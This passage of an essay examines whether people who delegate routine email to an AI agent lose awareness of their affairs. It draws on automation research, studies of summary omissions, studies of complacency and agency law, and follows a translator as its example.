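People who live or work together often divide up what they need to remember. One partner may know when the car insurance runs out, and the other knows to ask them. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory: each person remembers some things directly and, for the rest, remembers who knows them. *Google Effects on Memory*, which Wegner co-authored with Sparrow, extends the idea to computers. In its experiments, people remembered less of the information they expected to have access to later, but they were better at remembering where to find it.

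Knowing that the agent has the thread is often enough. If the accounts department phones about the March invoice, the translator can get the details from the agent within seconds, probably more accurately than from memory. The brochure may be just as easy to deal with. When she finds her mistake on the 18th, she will wonder whether the client has printed the brochure yet, and she can ask the agent. She doesn't need to remember the date, or even that the client mentioned one.

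Magen and Tomer-Offen are less optimistic about transactive memory. They found that people who relied on a list also lost track of its categories, so they suspect that memory for where things are may fade too. However, they tested categories of words, not locations, and location matters less when one agent can search everything. The translator always knows where to ask, but her problem is knowing when she has something to ask about.

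A false memory makes this worse, because if the translator is confident that the agency's deadline is Friday, she has no reason to check. Checking also fails when the record is wrong. If she asks the agent whether she is free on Tuesday, it will say yes, because none of its records include the museum's call. In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues found that people rarely noticed when experimenters had secretly altered their lists.

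The agent may also have information that the translator doesn't think to ask for. When it offers sixty days' credit to a client who always pays late, the payment reminders are in the mailbox, and it could find them at once if she asked. A human colleague who knew about the late payments would probably mention them unprompted, and an agent could too. But she would then be relying on it to recognize that the late payments matter when offering credit, which it failed to do when it made the offer.

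## Does watching an agent keep a person as informed as doing the work?

The translator who hands her routine mail to an agent now supervises work she used to do. Control-room operators and airline pilots went through the same change decades ago, and researchers have measured how it affected their understanding of the process they were overseeing. In many laboratory experiments, people who watched understood less than people who did the work. The few studies of professionals disagree, and an inbox differs enough from a cockpit that some of the findings hardly apply.

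### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can make the human part of the work harder. Designers automate partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they don't know how to specify. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Failures tend to come with unusual conditions, so the operator needs more skill than average to take over, but has had less practice because the machine has been doing the job.

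Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person can, so the person monitoring it can't verify each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

An operator's skills fade with disuse, but Bainbridge also described the loss of the operator's mental picture of the plant's present state, which she called working storage. It consists mostly of predictions and decisions the operator has already made and can use later, rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time for this and acts on very little information.

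The translator's working storage includes conclusions she reached while answering messages, such as "nothing more before Thursday" and "ask this client for the order number first". No message contains these conclusions. The agent can retrieve every email about the museum catalogue, but she would have to work out again what those emails mean for her week.

Bainbridge doubted that routine duties, such as the classic one of keeping a log, would keep operators involved, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who presses "approve" forty times a day could easily stop noticing what they are approving. She concluded that automation paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone still running the process could do. She reasoned largely from industrial experience, so testing her conclusion required a way to measure what operators know.

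### Stopping the task to ask questions

Researchers usually measure situation awareness by stopping a task without warning, hiding the displays and asking the person what was going on. They then compare the answers with the true state of the system. The best-known version of this method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory used with 24 aviators in a study of adaptive automation.

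*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) reports an experiment on situation awareness during a simple computer task. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. The computer's help ranged from none to doing the whole task. The researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked the students questions covering perception, understanding and projection, the three levels of situation awareness.

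In a version of this test for correspondence, a researcher would close the translator's mailbox on a Wednesday afternoon and ask her who is waiting for an answer, which promises conflict because they are due the same day, and which job will be late if the catalogue takes longer than planned.

This would count her as ignorant of anything she could have looked up in five seconds. That is fair in a cockpit, where there may be no time to look, but rather harsh for email. It is still a reasonable test of whether she would catch a mistake in a draft, since she will look something up only if what she already knows makes her suspicious.

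### The navigation experiment

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested five ways of dividing navigation decisions between people and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. People decided alone, received a recommendation, had the system act once they agreed, had it act unless they objected, or had no part in the decision. Having the system act once they agreed is close to draft-and-approve, and having no part in the decision is close to autonomous sending.

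When the expert system failed and everyone had to decide alone, people who had been working by hand recovered fastest, and those who had been under full automation recovered slowest. Awareness was also highest among people working by hand and lowest under full automation, with the three intermediate arrangements in between. So asking for a person's agreement preserved some awareness, but less than leaving the decision to the person.

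The loss was in understanding, the second level of situation awareness. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) summarises the finding that people can remain aware of low-level information while understanding less of what is changing. Similarly, the translator might know that an agency has written about Thursday but not realise that Thursday is now impossible.

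Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of reduced situation awareness under automation was a shift from active to passive processing. Kaber and Endsley describe a passive information processor as someone who observes the actions of another operator or a computer and accepts or rejects them, which fairly describes approving drafts. A translator choosing a delivery date has to weigh the length of the text, her other deadlines and how patient the client is, but she can approve a date the agent has chosen if she sees nothing obviously wrong with it.

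The pattern of results favours passive processing, because people who had stopped looking should have missed the basic facts as well, and they didn't. This is an inference, and other explanations are possible, including lapses of attention, too much trust in the system and poorer feedback.

Endsley and Kaber's fuller account of the boxes experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), reports that awareness was higher when the computer took over choosing between options, but recovery after a failure was worse when the computer carried out the actions. Higher awareness therefore doesn't always come with better recovery. Students working entirely by hand also let the most boxes reach the deadline, probably because they had too much to do. The translator, with fifty messages a day, may also have had too much to do before she had an agent.

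### The lumberjack effect

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation improves performance while everything works but makes it worse when the automation breaks down. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the farther they fall.

| What researchers measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
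| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

A correlation of +1 would mean that every increase in automation raised the measure, and −1 that every increase lowered it. The figures measure how consistent the direction of the change was, not how large the change was. For awareness, the direction was not very consistent. Five experiments found a loss, four found no difference and two found a gain.

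Another weakness of the awareness figure is that the meta-analysis combined experiments that asked people what they knew with indirect signs of lost awareness, such as following wrong advice from the automation without noticing. Treating a missed error as proof of lost awareness is circular, as critics of the concept complain, and it makes the figure less useful for deciding whether poor awareness causes people to miss errors.

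The harm seemed greatest when automation not only gathered and analysed information but also chose what to do. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, letting the automation choose had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, though only two of the six appear to have measured that performance. The proposed explanation was the generation effect, in which people who choose an action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation.

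In a mailbox, sorting messages and pointing out the urgent ones counts as handling information, while drafting a reply counts as making a decision, because a draft already contains one. Siegler lets his agents read his mail but rejects their drafts, so by this reasoning he has kept the more valuable half of the work, at least for the messages they show him.

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, found the same trade-off in a simulated chemical plant. More automation made the plant run better in normal conditions but led to poorer awareness and control when there was a fault. In their first experiment, however, with 101 psychology students, awareness did not differ between the levels of automation. Le Blanc and colleagues suspected that the students had too little training to follow the plant well enough for automation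 to make a difference. Similarly, a principal who already couldn't keep up with their inbox may have little awareness to lose when an agent takes over.

### Professional operators in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with varying help from a computerised system. With more automation, their situation awareness rose and their handling of failures did not get worse. They also did not show the fall in workload that the lumberjack model predicts.

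Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so we shouldn't expect laboratory results to hold for complex systems. If they are right, we can learn little about real work, including the translator's, from the experiments with boxes and imaginary chemical plants.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who include three of the meta-analysis's four authors, defended the lumberjack model in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Their most important objection is that the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistance itself breaks down or gives wrong advice, whereas in the test a valve in the plant failed to close while the computerised procedures kept working. A system designed to help crews manage faults would naturally help them manage that one.

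They also objected to how Jamieson and Skraaning had measured awareness. The crews judged which readings were important in a given situation, which a competent operator could do from general knowledge. The crews did not have to say whether a particular valve was open at that moment. Their own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The study also did not measure routine performance, which was needed for comparison with performance after a failure.

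The first two objections are persuasive, and they leave the question open for professionals. But the simulator result is still useful to the translator. If a courier loses a document or a client disputes a bill, the agent didn't cause the problem, and a working agent may well help her deal with it. The result from the nuclear crews gives no reason to expect the same help with a problem the agent has created, such as the job it accepted for Tuesday.

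### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different automatic systems and recorded how well the pilots managed without them.

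Pilots still flew fairly well by hand. They went off course in only one of 48 assignments on the arrival with both the autopilot and the system that gives steering instructions turned off. They made somewhat more speed and altitude errors than on the arrival with the autopilot on, but the difference was not significant.

Keeping track of the flight was much harder. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four read an altitude aloud from their chart but then failed to descend to it. Most could still operate the old navigation equipment, so the difficulty was remembering to check where they were and decide what came next.

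As Casner told Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

The pilots also had trouble with faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. All 16 remarked that something was wrong when an altimeter began to lag, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. Twelve followed the bad reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The translator could similarly notice that a draft seems slightly odd, yet approve it without opening the thread.

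About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight. But the study had 16 pilots and found only a correlation, so it is also possible that pilots who were worse at navigation found it harder to stay interested.

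Practice may also explain part of the contrast. Eleven pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep their skills sharp, while none practised the old way of navigating. But only two also practised with the steering instructions off, and the pilots' hand-flying without them still held up.

These pilots had lost the skill of staying aware, and the translator could lose it too. After a year with an agent, she might still write a good letter and be able to catch up on her affairs in an afternoon, but no longer have the habit of checking each new request against the rest of her week. If she then turned the agent off, she would catch up but could start losing track again within days.

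### From the control room to the inbox

*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper directly to office workers who monitor AI agents. *Humanwashing* (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that the control loops of robots and aircraft have no equivalent in systems that make decisions. A pilot moves a control and sees the aircraft respond, but a decision system takes in information from many places and doesn't routinely send the outcome back to each of them.

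Correspondence falls somewhere in between. If the agent gets a date wrong, the client may well write back to correct it. But the agent can deal with that message too, and the translator may never hear of it. *Humanwashing* also points out that Endsley and Kiris were concerned mainly with whether people stay informed, and less with who operates the controls. Their concern about staying informed also applies to email.

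The translator's biggest advantage is that she has more time to respond. Bainbridge thought that when a plant fails within seconds, only an automatic response would do, and even a good picture of the process would be useless. Most mistakes in routine mail can wait an hour. If the agent accepts a job for Tuesday and the translator finds out on Friday, she can read the thread, work out where her week stands and apologise. People in the navigation experiment lost time after the failure and had a poorer understanding. The translator should worry about the poorer understanding, because the lost time would matter a good deal in an aircraft but very little in an inbox.

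The translator can also turn the agent off for a day and let the messages wait. Bainbridge's straightforward solution to a failure was to shut the plant down, if that was simple and inexpensive, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Checking a single decision is easier too, since a two-line email takes seconds to read and the sent folder holds the agent's work word for word. Because she still answers ten messages a day herself, she never becomes a full-time monitor with nothing to do.

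All these advantages depend on her finding out that something has gone wrong. In the meta-analysis, failure meant a complete breakdown, so people knew they had to take over and do the task by hand. The email equivalent is an agent that goes offline, which would cause the translator little trouble because she would answer the forty messages herself. But when the agent accepts the job for Tuesday, it keeps working normally and gives her no reason to take over. Experiments on recovery therefore don't test whether she would notice the mistake, which is the step where she is most likely to fail.

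Bainbridge observed that automatic control in industry can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the trend doesn't show until it is beyond control. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine. The pilot did not notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. An agent can similarly placate a dissatisfied client with prompt, polite replies, so the person doesn't notice the problem until the client leaves.

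Control rooms counter this with instruments and alarms. A display can show a vessel's actual pressure next to the pressure it should have, and a horn can sound when the two diverge. The translator has no instrument that compares how much work she has promised for next week with how much she can do. Her calendar comes closest, but it doesn't include the museum's call.

The threads in the translator's mailbox are also mostly unrelated. In a plant, physical laws connect the readings, so an operator who knows the temperature and the flow can often tell that a pressure reading must be wrong. The translator can't infer from an agency's request for 3,000 words that a museum has changed its deadline. She has to know each fact separately, which makes gaps in her knowledge harder to notice. The separation also limits the damage from a mistake, because a wrong date given to one client usually affects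 nobody else unless two jobs need the same day.

The translator has had no training in supervising an agent, whereas nuclear operators hold licences and airline pilots practise in simulators. Her lack of training probably matters less than it seems to, because she knows her clients and her work better than any student in a laboratory knew the boxes on the screen. In that respect she is more like the professional crews, whose awareness did not suffer in the one study that tested them.

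A more serious difference is that the people in these experiments had the job of watching the screen, while the translator has other work to do as the agent answers her mail. Under draft-and-approve she sees each reply briefly, and under autonomous sending she may see none. Even with watching as their job, people in the navigation experiment understood less than those who made the decisions themselves. The experiments therefore probably underestimate what she would lose under autonomous sending, unless something else keeps her informed.

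## Can an agent's summary replace reading the messages?

The agent could keep the translator informed by telling her what was in the messages it answered. Many personal agents already write a daily summary. Google made Daily Brief, part of its Gemini app, free in the United States in September, as Li reported in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US* (2026). If the translator learned as much from five minutes with a summary as from an hour in the inbox, she would lose very little awareness by delegating her routine mail.

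### The case for reading less

Office workers open many emails for each conversation they answer. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for its office programs, with more than 6,000 workers at 56 large firms. Workers without Copilot opened about 164 messages a week and replied in 13 or 14 conversations. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a later analysis covering 66 firms, found that before the trial people spent 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a typical working week.

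Workers spent only about a minute on each message they opened, so without a summary they would often skim. The translator saw the printer's date in the last line of the brochure message, but on a busier morning she might have stopped at the news that the brochure had arrived. An agent reads to the last line every time. Long threads are even harder to follow. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, describes returning to 20 replies in one conversation, with everyone discussing different things.

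A short summary can teach people more than a longer text. In *ReLay* (2026), 50 people read plain-language summaries of research, some written by people and some by an AI they could question. They understood more with the AI, although its summaries averaged 285 words and the human-written ones 398. Asking more questions did not predict a larger gain in understanding.

Most routine mail is also not worth remembering, and forgetting it may help the translator remember her ten important messages. The summary needs to keep only the few routine facts that could matter later, such as a print date or a third late payment. She could then finish the day better informed than when she read everything in a hurry.

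### What happened when workers got Copilot

In the Copilot trial, firms gave a limited number of licences to randomly chosen workers. Dillon and colleagues estimated the effect of having a licence and the effect on people who used Copilot at least once a week, which was larger.

| Measure | Without Copilot | Change with a licence | Change for weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages opened per week | 164 | −9 | −24 |
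| Minutes spent reading email per week | 170 | −12 | −31 |
| Conversations replied to per week | 13.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Minutes from opening a message to replying | 476 | −18 | −46 |

Weekly users spent 18 per cent less time reading, replied sooner and answered nearly as many conversations. Dillon and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, concluded that Copilot helped people sort their inboxes and did not make them inattentive. The later analysis, which covered all time spent in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, found a bigger saving. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours there each week and gained almost four hours of email-free time in blocks of at least half an hour.

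The same figures show that people saw 24 fewer messages a week, or about 1,100 fewer in a 48-week working year. Many were probably newsletters or one-word thanks, but the researchers could not see what any message said, so they could not check what people had missed. The number of replies is a poor guide to this, because the translator would send the brochure client one reply whether or not she noticed the print date.

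Managers with a licence saved time mainly by opening fewer messages, while other staff mainly spent less time on each one. This is slightly worrying, because managers presumably have more to keep track of. The workers still ran their own inboxes, with an assistant from 2023 and 2024 that could summarise and draft messages. An agent that answers forty messages a day would leave far more unseen.

### Learning from a synthesis

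A summary could contain every important fact and still leave the reader with a weaker grasp of them. The marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. Participants typically learned about an everyday topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, either from a chatbot or by following links from a Google search. They could take as long as they liked, and then they wrote advice for a friend.

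People who had used the chatbot spent less time learning and felt they had learned less. Their advice was shorter and more generic, and it contained fewer facts. Other people, who did not know how the writers had done their research, found this advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it.

To rule out the possibility that the chatbot had simply supplied poorer material, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a chatbot-style summary (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*). Those who got the summary still gained shallower knowledge. So did people who read Google's AI Overview instead of its ordinary results, so the difference was not limited to ChatGPT.

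Melumad and Yun think people learn more when they have to find, interpret and combine the sources themselves. The translator does a little of this when she reads a reminder about a late invoice, remembers the one from the winter and concludes that this client pays late. If she reads "client X pays late" in a summary instead, she skips that work and may hold the conclusion less firmly.

Even if an agent's summary links to every email, the person may leave most of the emails unopened. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment with about 800 people in which the chatbot showed web links alongside its answers. Only about one participant in four clicked on any of them.

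These experiments exaggerate the danger to the translator in some respects. The participants were paid volunteers, many of them learning about a topic for an imaginary friend, and if they put little effort into their advice, it may understate what they knew. The translator also already knows her clients, so she can connect even a terse summary to what she knows about them. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), Melumad recommends AI for quick factual answers and doubts it mainly as a source of deep knowledge. By that standard, a summary should do well at telling the translator when the catalogue is due and less well at preparing her to decide whether a client deserves sixty days' credit.

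### What summaries leave out

Current evidence suggests that good models seldom invent things when they summarise, but often leave things out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared AI and expert answers to questions about cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, each gave 75 long answers with no invented or distorted statements. But GPT-5 left out 67 points that the experts had included, and Gemini left out 68.

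The experts also left out points that the papers supported. GPT-5 added 62 of these and Gemini added 51. An omission in this study therefore means only that a model left out something one expert had included, and some of the missing points may not have mattered.

*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system for finding gaps in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians each judged whether the ten most likely omissions from each of 25 summaries were meaningful. In 24 of the summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful, an average of 2.84 per summary. If two trained clinicians disagree this often about what belongs in a summary, an agent will have trouble guessing what a translator would want to know.

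Summaries can also overstate. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, reports that language models tend to generalise beyond their source. A summary might turn an agency's "Thursdays usually suit us" into "the agency accepts Thursdays". The survey also describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summary lacked details they would have used. A person reading her own mail is a skilled reader in this sense, since she can see the importance of details that would mean nothing to a stranger.

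Repeated summarising makes the loss worse. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed a news article along a chain of 100 retellings. People who read the original answered 81 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for those who read the final version. The final version kept the main facts but lost supporting details and who had said what. A morning summary involves only one or two steps, so the loss should be smaller. But she still needs to know who said what when two agencies both think they have booked her for Thursday.

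*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, an essay from October 2026, offers a simple model of how far a summary can usefully shrink. For a summary of length L, its value is

V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

R is how much of the source the reader could reconstruct, C is the attention the summary requires, and U is whether the reader can safely act on it. Cutting words at first raises the summary's value, because C falls faster than R. Below a certain length, though, the summary drops the conditions that make its claims true, and U and the value both fall sharply. For example, shortening "agreed to deliver on Thursday if the glossary arrives by Monday" to "agreed to deliver on Thursday" changes the promise. The essay supports this with an argument rather than measurements, so it doesn't establish how short a summary of forty emails can safely be.

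Routine email is also hard to condense. A two-line message is hardly longer than its summary, so an agent saves the translator time mostly by not mentioning some messages at all. The brochure message would be easy to leave out, since it asks for nothing and the agent has already answered it.

### When the summary repeats the mistake

Suppose a translator's client writes that a text must not go out before Friday, and the agent misreads this as a Friday deadline. To be safe, it promises delivery on Wednesday, then tells the translator, "Client needs the text by Friday; promised Wednesday." Because this summary is clear and matches the agent's reply, reading it would probably make her more confident in the mistake.

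An agent's summary is useful as a check when it can be right even though the reply is wrong. It loses much of that value when both come from the same reading of the message, which is the dependence problem. Suppose all 48 of the translator's wrong replies a year came from misreadings. If a second reader with the same error rate wrote the summaries, and its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, both would misread the same message about once in four years. If the agent wrote the summaries and always repeated its misreadings, the reply and the summary would both be wrong 48 times a year. The rate for a given agent lies somewhere in between, because a model may read a message correctly the second time.

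Gemini already summarises long threads and drafts replies in Gmail, according to Sood. In *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) report signs in the Gmail app that Google was developing a way to assign whole tasks to Gemini, which would wait for confirmation before sending any email. A user who read only Gemini's summary before confirming would be checking Gemini's reply against Gemini's own account of the messages.

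Using a second AI as the reader would help, but perhaps less than the arithmetic suggests. *OmitEHR* also tested how well a small language model, GPT-5-mini, could find omissions in the same 25 hospital summaries. It found an omission that both clinicians accepted in only 12 summaries, half as many as the specialised system. Two models may overlook the same details, especially those that seem unimportant unless one knows the patient or the client.

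A second reader would not have prevented the rush job on Tuesday, because the museum's call was not in the mailbox. Even a dependent summary could help here if it were specific enough. "Accepted a rush job for Tuesday" might remind the translator of the call, but "two new jobs confirmed, no conflicts" would not.

### What a human assistant has to pass on

People delegated their correspondence long before AI, and a good human assistant can leave an employer better informed than a full inbox would. But the same assistant often writes the reply and reports on it, so employers have always had to depend on the assistant's own account. The law deals with part of this problem by requiring agents to disclose any information that may be relevant to the agency, a rule quoted in an old legal treatise, Chest of Books' *Liability Of Principal To Third Parties Part 3*.

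The law then generally treats the principal as knowing what the agent knows, if the fact matters to the agent's duties. This is called imputation. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, reports that a federal appeals court applied the rule to a dispute over terms of sale that came with building products. Customers can thus be bound by terms that only their contractor had a chance to read. The main exception, discussed in Loewenstein (2013), *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, covers an agent acting entirely against the principal's interests.

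Suppose the translator's human assistant reads that the brochure goes to the printer on the 20th and doesn't tell her. In a later dispute, a court could treat her as having known the date. This rule protects the client, who shouldn't suffer for poor communication in the translator's office. It doesn't improve the translator's situation awareness, but by making her answerable for knowledge she doesn't have, it gives her a strong reason to employ someone who passes things on.

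An AI agent does not fit this law neatly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship of trust between two persons who both consent to it. Software is not a person and owes the translator no duty that a court could enforce against it. She would probably still be responsible, because the client wrote to her own address and she chose what would read the message.

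Human assistants also learn from what they see and hear around them, which an agent with access only to a mailbox cannot do. An assistant in the same room might have heard the museum's call, or noticed the translator groan at a client's name and mentioned that client's next email. But an AI agent reads every message in full and can produce the original on request, long after an assistant would have forgotten it.

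### Who really decides

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), modelled what happens when one person has the right to decide and another is better informed. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike at first, at least one of which would be disastrous. Either of them may learn what the projects are worth. If the boss does, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because that is safer than choosing blindly. If neither does, they do nothing. The boss always keeps the right to decide, but the subordinate has real authority when only he knows what the projects are worth.

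Say that the boss's favourite project is worth B to her, and that she finds out which it is with probability E. The subordinate finds out with probability e, and his favourite is worth on average a fraction α of B to her. Leaving aside the effort of finding out, she can expect

B × [E + (1 − E) × e × α]

Being informed is therefore worth B × (1 − eα) to her, which shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and his interests come closer to hers. If one in 200 of the agent's replies is wrong, eα is 199/200, and informing herself about a message is worth only 1/200 of a good reply to the translator. This is the most exact argument that delegation is harmless, but it treats a wrong reply as merely worthless. If a wrong reply did as much harm as 99 good ones did good, informing herself would be worth half a good reply per message, and reading each message might easily be worth a minute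 of her time.

The comparison with an AI agent works best when a person approves the agent's drafts. A translator who approves drafts without knowing the background has formal authority, but the agent has most of the real authority. Siegler rejects his agents' drafts but lets them choose which mail he hears about, so he has kept real authority over his replies and lost some over what gets his attention.

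An agent with real authority may also apply preferences that its principal never expressed. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five language models play a professor receiving emailed requests for articles, data or a CV. The models granted every request that came singly. When they could grant only one of two, three large models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to favour people from poorer countries, while two small ones favoured people from the Global North, roughly the richer countries. The simulation forced a choice, whereas a real agent could ask its principal. Still, if two agencies want the translator's only free day, the product she uses might determine which one gets it. A summary that lists only accepted jobs would not show her that the agent had chosen between them.

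Aghion and Tirole's model fits less well when the agent misjudges how much information it has. In the model, the subordinate makes a recommendation only if he has found out what the projects are worth. The translator's agent accepts the Tuesday job because its records look complete, so she can't judge much from its confidence about whether she needs to check for herself.

The economists also saw a drawback to keeping control, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to find things out. An AI agent doesn't obviously have this problem. It will search the thread just as thoroughly for a translator who rejects half its drafts, so she can keep formal authority without making its searches less thorough.

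## Why do people check a reliable agent less?

When an agent gets 199 of every 200 replies right, nearly every check finds no errors. A translator might spend twenty seconds reading a polite note about an invoice, then approve it unchanged. After a few months of this, she will probably skim the drafts, and later she may stop reading them. She may have become less attentive because the agent has been dependable, or she may have correctly concluded that most checks aren't worth her time. In the second case, she has done nothing wrong, even when an error gets through.

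### Complacency and bias

Researchers distinguish automation complacency, which is checking a system too little because it has been reliable, from automation bias, which is following an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. A translator is being complacent if she approves her agent's draft reply accepting a rush job for Tuesday without reading it. She is showing automation bias if she reads the draft, half remembers that Tuesday is difficult, and assumes the agent checked her calendar.

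Automation bias can make people act on wrong advice even when they know better in principle. In one flight-simulator study, every pilot who got a false alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never do this in response to such an alert, and would only reduce the engine's power to idle. Automation bias can also make people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and in those cases it is hard to distinguish from complacency.

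Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that both depend on how people direct their attention. Experts are prone to both, and ordinary practice doesn't cure either, though practice with deliberately introduced failures may help more. Complacency appears when other work competes for people's attention.

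### The flight-simulator experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand. A computer checked for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed.

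*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a 24-person experiment of the same design in more detail. The display had four gauges, and 16 malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. Usually a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre.

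For one group, the computer's reliability was constant: it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of these people, and 9 for the other half. For the second group, the number it caught alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the people with variable automation caught significantly more of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up.

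Within the constant group, it made no difference whether the computer caught 14 malfunctions or 9. So people in this experiment relaxed because the automation was steady, even when it performed badly. The 1992 report explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and keep that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. An agent that makes one mistake a week will seem very steady to the translator.

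The result depended on the participants having other jobs to do. When the 1993 participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. A 1989 air-traffic experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration also did not find the expected loss of alertness when people monitored traffic with a computer's help.

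This is a problem for the translator, who got an agent so that she could do other things. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that anyone using an AI agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. She might do better to read all forty drafts in one sitting, which would take about 13 minutes, than to approve each one in the middle of a translation.

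### Why rare errors slip through

Participants in the simulator had to catch at least two failures every ten minutes, whereas the translator's agent makes about one mistake a week. If she reads all 200 drafts in a week and recognises 60 per cent of the errors, she has about a 55 per cent chance of finding none that week and about a 30 per cent chance of finding none for two weeks running. If the agent made only one mistake in 2,000 replies, she would find none in about 94 weeks out of 100. Two weeks without finding an error are therefore very weak evidence of which kind of agent she has, although they will feel like good evidence that she can relax.

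When a person misses the agent's errors, the agent seems even more reliable to her. For example, if she approves a reply with a wrong date and nobody complains for a month, she counts that reply as correct during that month.

Her expectations probably also change how she reads. Someone who expects a draft to be right has little reason to compare it with anything and may judge it on a quick impression. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that its answers were accurate. An agent's replies are nearly always fluent, even when they are wrong.

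### The case for checking rarely

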